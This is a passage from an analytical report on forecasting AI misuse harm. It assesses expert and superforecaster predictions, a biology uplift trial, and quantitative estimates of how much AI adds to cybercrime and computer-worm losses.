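Suppose AI lets criminals make 50% more attempts, but better defences cut the success rate from 4% to 2.5%, and the average loss per successful attempt stays the same. Total losses fall by about 6%, since 1.5 × 2.5 / 4 ≈ 0.94. A forecaster could therefore be right that AI would increase attacks but wrong that losses would rise. British banks saw a milder version of this in 2025, when attempted scams rose much faster than losses.

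In 2024, the NCSC expected defenders' use of AI to offset some of AI's effect on attacks, and said more work was needed to find out how much. Neither Gartner nor FIRST forecast damage, and an extra 40,000 published flaws could come with higher or lower losses.

The surge has already created extra work for the volunteers and companies who maintain software, which counts of attacks don't include. They have to read every report, whether or not an attacker would ever use the flaw. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in October 2026. Cornelißen writes that they now handle these in public so that more people can help assess and fix them.

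## 2022 to 2026: Forecasts from expert panels and forecasting tournaments

Between 2022 and 2026, forecasting organisations asked hundreds of experts and superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of AI progress and of the harm it might cause. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, but they overestimated how much it would help novices in a controlled experiment in a biology laboratory. Most of their forecasts of actual harm are still open, and some will never be possible to score.

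### How structured forecasts work

Unlike Deloitte and Gartner, the organisers of a structured forecast decide in advance how to settle each question, ask many people for probabilities and score the answers afterwards.

Pooling many answers usually improves accuracy. Suppose two forecasters give 60% and 90% to an event that then happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, but their average forecast, 75%, scores a better 0.0625. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that pooling also improved scores in real tournaments, to 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for regular forecasters.

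Pooling helps because individual errors partly cancel out, so it helps little when everyone is wrong in the same direction. If the two forecasters had said 10% and 20%, their scores would have averaged 0.725 and the pooled forecast would have scored 0.7225, only slightly better.

The superforecasters' record also comes mostly from another field. Most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Success there doesn't guarantee the same skill on questions about AI.

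### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions to 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

Both groups were too cautious in forecasting AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to the eventual results of three language model tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

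| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we score the Olympiad forecasts as answers to a yes-or-no question, the experts get a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

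These four misses are weaker evidence than four independent ones, because all four resulted from rapid improvement in language models. They also don't show that the participants were pessimistic about technology in general. The median expert predicted that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it gives little help in deciding whose risk estimates to trust. Because the questions covered subjects such as AI tests, energy and weapons, the results also don't measure how well anyone predicts losses from fraud or cybercrime.

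### Underestimates of AI progress

Forecasters had made the same mistake in an earlier contest. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, had professional superforecasters predict the best MATH score that AI would reach by June 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they expected 12.7%, that many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, and that AI did far better. Forecasters were too low again in a contest about 2023, but the actual MATH score of 69.6% fell close to the middle of Steinhardt's own forecast, at the 41st percentile. A forecaster can apparently correct for a large miss after seeing one.

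Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run monthly surveys of a panel of experts called LEAP, which had 339 members when Murphy and colleagues described it. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. AI had already reached 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

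AI progress in mathematical research was faster still. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If so, the 60% forecast was not bad in itself, with a Brier score of 0.16, but the early date suggests that most experts expected a much longer wait. Todd, who is on the panel and expects faster progress than most of its members, had given only a 7% chance of this by December 2027.

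Even forecasts for the next few months have been too low. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In a survey that began in April 2026, experts predicted that the best system would succeed 80% of the time on 3.4-hour tasks by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR had measured 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes making a forecast in January that looked much too conservative by March, although METR's estimates for such long tasks are very uncertain.

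The error is common but not universal. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the pooled forecast in its 2025 survey was about right on test scores. The same organisation's scenario, AI 2027, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put actual progress on its measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%. Todd also credits most forecasters with correctly expecting no large effect on employment or GDP by late 2026. Most forecasters were therefore more accurate about AI's effects on the economy than about its test scores, and forecasts of misuse harm also concern AI's effects.

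### The 2025 biorisk study

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. It asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that likelihood would change if AI reached certain abilities.

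One of these abilities was matching the best of five virologist teams on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory experiments. For other questions, forecasters assumed that AI had enabled some share of non-experts to make influenza virus.

| Condition | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
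| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are protections that stop users from tricking AI into giving forbidden help, models that nobody outside the company can download, and mandatory screening of customers who order synthetic DNA and similar material. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers to questions about AI's abilities.

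*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to pass the virology test until after 2030, a forecast that proved wrong. The researchers then commissioned a comparison with human teams and found that OpenAI's o3 had already passed. They tested o3 in April 2025, a few months after the survey.

Nobody can score the risk forecast yet, and the end of 2028 will hardly help, because 0.3% and 1.5% will both get nearly perfect Brier scores if no such epidemic occurs. Suppose the yearly risk stays constant at one of these two levels. The number of years without an epidemic needed to favour the lower level by ten to one is

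ln 10 / ln(0.997 / 0.985) ≈ 190

An epidemic in 2028 would be strong evidence for the higher figure, but it wouldn't show that AI was responsible.

Combining the two forecasts to put the current risk at 1.5%, now that AI has passed the test, is sound only if the experts judged correctly what passing would mean. They may have assumed that an AI system this good at answering virology questions would also be good at guiding a beginner through the work. Another reason for caution is that the median expert in the table rated enabling half of non-experts to make a live virus as slightly less dangerous than a high test score, even though it is much closer to an epidemic. The difference may be noise, but if so, these conditional estimates are too rough to support fine distinctions.

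### Predictions of an uplift trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 that tested how much AI helps beginners. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The main measure was how many people in each group completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

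The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column of the table below is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
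|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' prediction | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists' prediction | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters' prediction | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Only four of the 77 people in the AI group finished all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group. A 27% success rate in the AI group would have meant about 21. Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and virologists were furthest away, the reverse of the order on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. Perhaps people who do laboratory work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. But this is one result, and the groups of forecasters were small.

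The trial provides much weaker evidence about uplift itself. Because there were so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every predicted ratio in the table. The forecasters were plainly wrong about how many novices would succeed with AI, but they could still have been right that AI would double the success rate.

Other results from the trial suggest a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, though they seldom finished.

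The benefit of AI may depend heavily on the kind of work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without on biology problems solved on a computer. Fraud and hacking also take place mostly on computers, so the small effect in the laboratory is a poor guide to how much AI helps with those crimes.

It's also unclear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside the laboratory. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers points out that 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image, though pictures might have helped them find mistakes. Real attackers might learn to use AI better over several months. But the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a lone attacker would have to obtain.

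These results show that forecasters do not always underestimate AI. By early 2025, o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, years earlier than most predictions. A few months later, however, AI gave novices less practical help than most forecasters expected. Raising every forecast of harm to correct for earlier underestimates would have made the forecasts of this trial less accurate.

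Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Before the results, the median forecast was 0.3%, the same as the experts' unconditional estimate in the earlier study. The earlier panel had put the risk at 1.5% if AI passed the virology test. AI had passed it by the time of the second forecast, but that forecast did not show the fivefold increase. The two panels had different members, and the second may have expected AI companies to adopt strong safeguards.

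After seeing the results, the forecasters revised their median estimate to 0.2%. They also predicted that if researchers repeated the trial, 7% of novices with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. For 2026, the middle half of the answers ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, only one result, five people succeeding, would fall in that range, so the close agreement shouldn't be mistaken for precision. The forecasters may also have tied their predictions too closely to the result they had just seen, as newer models could help novices much more.

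### A question about a state cyberattack

The research organisation RAND also ran a public forecasting site. In December 2025 it asked whether a state would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country with an AI-enabled cyberattack before 1 July 2026. Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts. The pooled probability was 4% when the question closed, and the event did not happen.

A clear forecasting question needs detailed rules. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) lists the 19 countries and the types of infrastructure that count, and the kinds of organisation that can attribute an attack to a state. It gives examples of sufficient disruption, such as an outage of at least two hours or losses above $1 million. Espionage alone does not count, which excludes cases like the one Anthropic had disclosed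 a month earlier, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80% to 90% of a spying campaign.

The 4% forecast has a Brier score of 0.0016, but this is weak evidence of the forecasters' skill. If the true probability had been 20%, the event would still have had an 80% chance of not happening, and a forecast of 20% would have earned a good score of 0.04. The observed outcome is only 1.2 times as likely under a true probability of 4% as under one of 20% (0.96 / 0.80 = 1.2).

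The 4% is also the last forecast before the deadline, when there was almost no time left for an attack. Forecasting was harder in December, with six months to go, so a fairer score would average the crowd's forecasts over the whole period.

The answer also depended on reporting, because an attack counted as AI-enabled if credible reports described it that way. If nobody noticed the use of AI in an attack, the answer would have stayed "no". The question was precise enough to settle, but it measured publicly identified use of AI rather than uplift.

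### The panel's forecasts of internet crime losses

In May and June 2026, the LEAP panel forecast the losses that victims would report to the FBI's IC3, depending on how fast AI progresses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table below adds a trend line that continues the 26% growth of 2025.

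| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Difference | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 24% | $26 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 43% | $42 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 52% | $84 billion |

The forecasts for 2031 imply that losses will grow from the $20.9 billion recorded in 2025 by about 14% a year with slow progress and 22% with rapid progress. The median expert therefore expects losses to grow more slowly than they did in 2025, even if AI becomes as good as the best humans. This is reasonable after several years of very fast growth, but it makes the forecast less alarming than the $70 billion suggests. However, the experts gave a one-in-four chance of losses of at least $93 billion in the rapid case.

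The 52% difference between the slow and rapid scenarios leaves out what today's AI tools already contribute to cybercrime. Both scenarios include AI, as all of Deloitte's did, and criminals in the slow one can still write messages with chatbots and clone voices. This is one reason the institute writes that its scenarios let it only "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress.

Rapid progress could also raise losses without giving criminals new abilities, because people might be richer, hold more cryptocurrency and make more payments online. If these changes alone made losses 15% higher, more effective crime would account for a 32% increase rather than 52% (1.52 / 1.15 ≈ 1.32). Better defences would reduce losses, and Lukosiute and colleagues think that defensive uses of AI may offset some of what attackers gain. The forecast combines all of these effects with any change in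 how often victims complain to the FBI.

Many of the panel's experts cited misuse as a reason to expect higher losses, naming deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages. But the institute did not ask them to divide the total between these and other causes. The $24 billion difference in 2031 is 27 times the $893 million in losses from 2025 complaints that mentioned AI.

The 2026 forecasts are also doubtful because they differ between scenarios by more than AI could plausibly cause so soon. About 40% of the year had passed when the experts answered, so losses up to then were the same in every scenario. If those losses were $10 billion, the forecasts imply another $15 billion for the rest of the year with slow AI progress by 2030 and $21 billion with rapid progress, a difference of 40% within seven months. Some experts may have reasoned that rapid progress by 2030 would mean criminals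 already had better tools than anyone realised. Others may simply have given a higher number for the more dramatic scenario.

The 52% also compares two medians, which can differ from what a typical expert believes. Suppose three experts give these answers for 2031:

| Expert | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 billion | $70 billion | 133% |
| B | $46 billion | $48 billion | 4% |
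| C | $60 billion | $75 billion | 25% |

The medians are $46 billion and $70 billion, as in the survey, and the second is 52% higher. But the median of the three experts' individual increases is 25%. The institute could avoid this problem by calculating each expert's increase before taking the median, as it did when it estimated AI's share of the risk of a global catastrophe.

The survey's question about a major disaster also mixes causes. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Forecasters thought the most likely causes included both cyberattacks and accidental errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The forecast could therefore come true without anyone having misused AI.

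The FBI's total for 2026 will be the first check on the loss forecasts, though a weak one. If losses grow by 26% again, they will reach about $26 billion, close to the forecast for slow progress, but that would tell us very little about AI in 2030. Nobody will be able to score the 52% itself, because at most one of the two conditions will have been met by 2031. Possibly neither will be, since the panel also considers a moderate scenario. In 2025 the average expert gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, which left about half for the moderate scenario.

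## 2025 to 2026: Estimating how much AI adds to the harm

Criminals use AI in both of the panel's scenarios for internet crime, so the difference between them doesn't measure the total harm AI adds. Since late 2025, researchers at GovAI and SaferAI have tried to estimate that harm more directly. GovAI has produced a usable baseline of about $500 billion a year for cybercrime worldwide, far below the trillion-dollar estimates. But nobody has measured the percentage by which AI raises that figure, and different methods can give estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten.

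### A baseline of $500 billion

Lukosiute and colleagues took seven of the 27 estimates in their review directly from the original sources and worked out the other 20 themselves from surveys, crime reports, cryptocurrency records and similar data. They then built their own total from the evidence they trusted most.

| Part of the total | Main evidence | Estimate | Most important assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
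| Individuals' losses | Survey of about 10,000 American adults, 2020 | $200 billion | How much of all cybercrime the survey covered |
| Businesses' losses and response costs | Survey of 2,180 British businesses, 2025 | $200 billion | All incidents together cost three times as much as the worst one |
| Defence | Market research on security spending | $100 billion | Half of security spending goes on prevention |

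The American survey covered six types of crime and implies an average loss of $49 per adult a year. Bank and card fraud accounts for $38 of this, although only 1.1% of respondents, or roughly 108 people, had lost money to it. Lukosiute and colleagues adjusted the $49 for inflation and for types of crime the survey left out, then scaled it up to the American population and the world economy.

In the British survey, 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack within a year. Of these, 16% suffered a harmful result, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. The average across all businesses, including those that lost nothing, is therefore:

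0.43 × 0.16 × £8,260 × 1.28 dollars per pound ≈ $730

The researchers had no survey data on what the other incidents cost, so they multiplied by three, which they call a subjective judgement. If only the worst incident cost anything, the worldwide figure for businesses would be about $60 billion. If every attack cost as much as the worst one, the figure would exceed $1 trillion, because affected businesses reported roughly 20 attacks a year on average.

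The calculation for individuals is also inconsistent. The report lists 14% as the share of cybercrime that the American survey covered, but the formula beside it uses 30%. The formula gives $207 billion with 30% and $444 billion with 14%. The report prints $240 billion, which matches neither. Using 14% would raise the overall total to about $740 billion.

Lukosiute and colleagues give a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would still contain that higher total. They don't show a calculation for the interval, so it appears to be a judgement too. In the report's outline, they give a narrower range of $200 billion to $550 billion, but they don't explain where it comes from. It is probably left over from an earlier draft, because the outline also lists an analysis of ransomware costs that isn't in the appendices.

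### From a percentage to dollars

The formula for AI's contribution is simple:

extra damage = baseline × percentage uplift

The uplift needed to add a given amount changes a great deal across the 90% interval.

| Extra damage per year | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
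| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |

These amounts matter because some companies and lawmakers use similar ones as thresholds for severe harm. As of March 2026, OpenAI's safety framework referred to "hundreds of billions" of dollars, while the AI company xAI and a California law, SB53, used $1 billion. Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a threshold similar to OpenAI's, but the company later dropped it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the $500 billion baseline to compare companies' thresholds for cyberattacks, so any error in the baseline would affect that comparison.

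It isn't clear that such thresholds apply to ordinary cybercrime. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that companies' frameworks usually concern single catastrophic events, whereas the damage from cybercrime comes from many separate incidents. A company could therefore conclude that AI adds $100 billion a year to fraud and still not have crossed its own threshold. The European Union's code of practice lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a risk that AI developers must assess, and the researchers think this could cover a large increase in small attacks.

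The formula also fails for attacks that have never happened, because any percentage of zero is zero. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a July 2026 study of a cyberattack that would leave around 100 million people in the United States without power for roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a power grid, so past losses are almost no help in estimating how much harm AI might add.

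### Why yearly totals can't show the increase

Losses reported to the FBI grew by 21% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. If AI raised losses by 20% over five years, it would add about 3.7 percentage points to growth each year, much less than the normal year-to-year variation. A 2% increase over the same period would add only 0.4 points a year.

Changes in the share of victims who complain could also hide an effect of this size or be mistaken for one. Worldwide estimates are even less suited to detecting such an effect, since the top of GovAI's interval is ten times the bottom.

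AI could also affect several parts of the total at once. Lukosiute and colleagues divide cybercrime damage into the number of potential victims, the share who become victims and the average loss. AI might help criminals reach more people while banks use it to limit each loss, and the total would show only the combined effect.

### Modelling attacks step by step

Researchers can instead break an attack into parts and ask how much AI would change each one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this at SaferAI for nine types of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Their basic formula is:

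yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. Experts estimated how these values would change if AI could solve particular tasks on Cybench or BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability. A computer simulation then combined their estimates and the uncertainty around them.

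The results suggest that the best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected harm from seven of the nine types of attack. The proportional increase was largest for amateur phishing. No single factor explained most of the increase across the nine models, so a study that measured only attackers' success rates could miss a large part of it.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They assessed only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. That scenario alone required each expert to make about 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts.

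On the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total harm, sometimes more than ten times as large. No data on actual attacks can show which group was closer, but eight of the nine results depend on the simulated experts.

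Some of those results also reflect how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. AI appeared to reduce the harm in two scenarios, espionage by top states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that current tools could mislead skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the average by leaving out rare disasters. For example, a hypothetical attack with a 90% chance of costing $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $100 million has an average cost of $10.9 million. If an expert gives a range of $1 million to $3 million for the same attack with AI, then AI seems to cut the average by about 80%.

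Multiplying many estimates also compounds any error they share. If ten factors are each 10% too high, the result is about 2.6 times the correct value, since 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6. The link between test scores and crime is another weak point, because the phishing estimates depend on two tests that don't measure the ability to deceive people.

One commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that asking experts directly for the yearly harm would give better estimates, especially if the experts knew more about an AI model than its test scores. This might improve accuracy, but it would make disagreements harder to resolve. Two experts whose totals are $1 billion and $10 billion may disagree about the number of attackers, their success rate or the damage, and estimating each step separately shows where they differ.

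Estimates tied to test scores also go out of date quickly. In November 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that two newer models then substantially exceeded that pace. Researchers can enter a new score into SaferAI's models, but once AI solves every task on a test, the score can't rise.

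Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Their nine scenarios also cover only part of cybercrime, so the results don't provide a percentage that can be applied to GovAI's $500 billion.

### A model of AI-enabled worms

In July 2026 GovAI published a simpler model of one severe type of attack. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, focusing on those that destroy or encrypt data. They estimate that the two worst cases, both in 2017, cost about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya). Both used hacking tools that had leaked from the US National Security Agency only weeks earlier.

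The leak suggests that the hardest part of such an attack is obtaining what the researchers call an "elite exploit", code that takes control of widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. The researchers asked how much the risk would rise if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write one within three months, assuming that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards.

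For each class of attacker, the model multiplies the chance that they could launch a worm by the chance that they would want to. If pᵢ is the result for class i, the chance of at least one attack in a year is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

The expected damage is P multiplied by the cost of an attack. For example, if two classes each have a 10% chance of launching a worm that would cost $10 billion, P is 19% and the expected damage is $1.9 billion a year. If AI raises one class's chance to 30%, P rises to 37% and the expected damage to $3.7 billion, so AI has added $1.8 billion.

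With real estimates from the report's authors, cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, the model gives roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in added harm from AI. That is 0.2% to 2% of the $500 billion baseline, though the comparison is inexact because the worm estimates include lost production, which the baseline mostly leaves out.

Halstead and Righetti also asked the experts and superforecasters for their overall estimates for 2026, without going through the model.

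| | Without further AI progress | With AI that writes elite exploits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion worm, median expert | 12% | 41% | 3.5 |
| Chance of a $10 billion worm, median superforecaster | 5% | 15% | 3 |
| Expected damage from all worms, median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 |
| Expected damage from all worms, median superforecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 |

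The ratios are fairly similar, but the dollar amounts are doubtful. Halstead and Righetti find the respondents' starting levels of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible, because major worms have cost only about $1 billion a year on average since 2009. Taken at face value, the experts' answers mean that AI would add $52 billion a year in harm. If their ratio of 4.5 is applied to the historical average instead, AI would add only $3.5 billion a year.

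The historical average is also uncertain because it comes from two attacks in the same year that used the same leaked tools, which makes them close to a single event. The survey was small, with 8 experts and 13 superforecasters in its first round and 4 experts in its second. The model is also not fully independent of SaferAI's work, since *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper to SaferAI's study, credits Halstead, Righetti and Lukosiute as advisers or reviewers.

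The forecasts of AI's abilities soon looked too cautious. The median expert expected AI to reach the elite-exploit level in 2031 or 2032 (the report gives both dates), and the median superforecaster expected it two years earlier. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos produced 181 for the same flaws. Halstead and Righetti think that a freely available version without safeguards might already meet their condition.

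Greater ability does not guarantee an attack. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers announced a prototype AI worm that had spread across a test network without human help (The Star, *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI*, 2026). By the end of July, nobody had documented an AI worm outside a laboratory, according to Limacher's *AI Worms* (2026).

The absence of an attack is consistent with the model, because even a 41% yearly chance leaves most years without a major worm. But the Toronto prototype suggests a gap in the model. The prototype exploits known flaws, so an attacker who copied it might do serious damage on badly maintained networks without an elite exploit.

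### Trials with and without AI

Murray and colleagues say that researchers would ideally compare attackers' success rates with and without AI. If researchers assign people to the two groups at random, the difference in success rates measures uplift directly, at least for the task in the trial. The 2025 biology trial used this design, but so few people in either group succeeded that it could not rule out a large effect.

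Detecting a small effect requires a large trial. If 10% of people fall for a phishing email written by hand and 12% fall for one written with AI, AI's uplift is 20%. Researchers would need about 3,800 recipients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company could do this by sending harmless test emails to its staff. A trial of hacking would need thousands of skilled participants, and no researcher can recruit the elite teams that spy for governments.

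A successful trial would still measure only part of the uplift. It can show that AI-written emails deceive more people, but the organisers decide how many emails to send. Real criminals might use the time they save to send ten times as many, and they might also run out of bank accounts for receiving the money. Trials can test only existing AI, so their results may be out of date once a better model appears.

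### Signs of AI use in crime

Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for signs of AI's effect that might appear before a change in total losses does. Examples include AI-written code in malicious software, criminals' discussions of AI tools, and changes in the number of workers at scam operations. A standing panel of experts would study this evidence for a representative set of crimes and judge whether AI's uplift had passed a level such as 20%. The researchers have not yet tested this system.

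Signs of AI use are easier to find than signs that AI increased the harm. If AI wrote half the code in a gang's new ransomware, it may have let the gang attack victims it could not have reached before, or it may only have saved a programmer a week of work. The share of malicious software containing AI-written code could rise from 5% to 80% without any increase in losses.

Employment in scam operations is not clearly a better measure, because AI could raise or lower it. Many of these operations rely on forced labour, and the United Nations estimates that about 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia may be forced to work in them. If AI makes each worker 50% more productive, a gang that had 90 workers can steal the same amount with 60. But each worker now earns the gang more, so it may expand to 120 instead. Police raids and changes in migration would also affect the numbers.

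The data on these operations are very poor. Lukosiute and colleagues estimated the operations' yearly revenue at $0.7 billion to $35 billion based on the ransoms that gangs demand for releasing workers, and at $111 billion to $300 billion based on the workers' reported monthly targets. The highest figure is about 400 times the lowest, so researchers could not detect a modest effect of AI from changes in revenue.

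Insurance claims offer another possible sign, because insurers know how much they paid and often investigate the cause. Resilience's *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026) reports that none of the insurer's losses in the first half of 2026 came from an AI-specific form of attack. But over two years, phishing, other deception and transfer fraud rose from 17.7% of its losses to 85.3%. The AI-specific category covers attacks such as hijacking a company's own AI system, and would miss an ordinary phishing email that a chatbot wrote. The share may have risen because deception improved, but it would also rise if other losses fell.

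### How AI-assisted defence changes the estimate

AI also helps people prevent crime, which could offset some of the harm from criminals' use of it, or even reduce harm overall. Murray and colleagues left out changes in defence because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. Their results therefore describe a case in which attackers improve and defences stay the same.

Halstead and Righetti expect the balance between attackers and defenders to change over time. AI can help attackers find flaws and write exploits, and it can help software companies find and fix the same flaws, but it does less to make users install updates. They think 90% of users of widely used software install an update between two weeks and three months after its release, so new AI capabilities would probably increase the risk during that period. Defenders might begin to benefit after 6 to 12 months, once companies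 have released new products that they checked with AI.

An estimate of how much harm AI adds can depend on how long researchers measure the effect. Suppose a new model adds $6 billion of damage in its first three months and then prevents $1 billion a month. AI has added $6 billion of damage after three months, but after a year it has reduced damage by a net $3 billion.

In the worm survey, the median respondent thought that giving selected defenders access to a model four months before everyone else would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, though several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough. The median respondent also thought that safeguards on a model that outsiders could not download would help, but mainly against less skilled attackers.

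Lukosiute and colleagues warn that small businesses, hospitals and poorer countries may gain less from AI-based security than large companies. If losses at large companies fell by $10 billion while losses elsewhere rose by $10 billion, total losses would not change, even though many victims would be worse off.

Their baseline also counts spending on defence as damage. If AI led companies to spend $20 billion more on security and this cut losses by $15 billion, total damage would rise by $5 billion even though criminals stole less. An estimate of uplift should therefore report losses and defence spending separately.

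### A worked example

An invented example shows how these pieces fit together. Suppose that writing messages takes 30% of a fraudster's working time and that AI makes this step ten times faster. The same work now takes 73% of the original time:

0.70 + 0.30 / 10 = 0.73

The fraudster's output can rise by at most 37%, since 1 / 0.73 ≈ 1.37. Even if AI wrote the messages instantly, the limit would be 43%, because the other 70% of the work would take as long as before. If the 37% applies to crimes that make up 40% of losses, the overall uplift is about 15%:

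0.37 × 0.40 ≈ 0.148

That is $74 billion a year on the central baseline, or $15 billion to $148 billion across the 90% interval. This treats the whole baseline as losses that grow with fraud, including $100 billion of defence spending. Without that spending, the central figure would be $59 billion.

But fraudsters also have to collect the money without getting caught. Suppose their network of bank accounts and helpers can handle only 15% more money. Losses from the affected crimes can then rise by only 15%, however many more people the fraudsters deceive. The overall uplift falls to 6%, or $30 billion.

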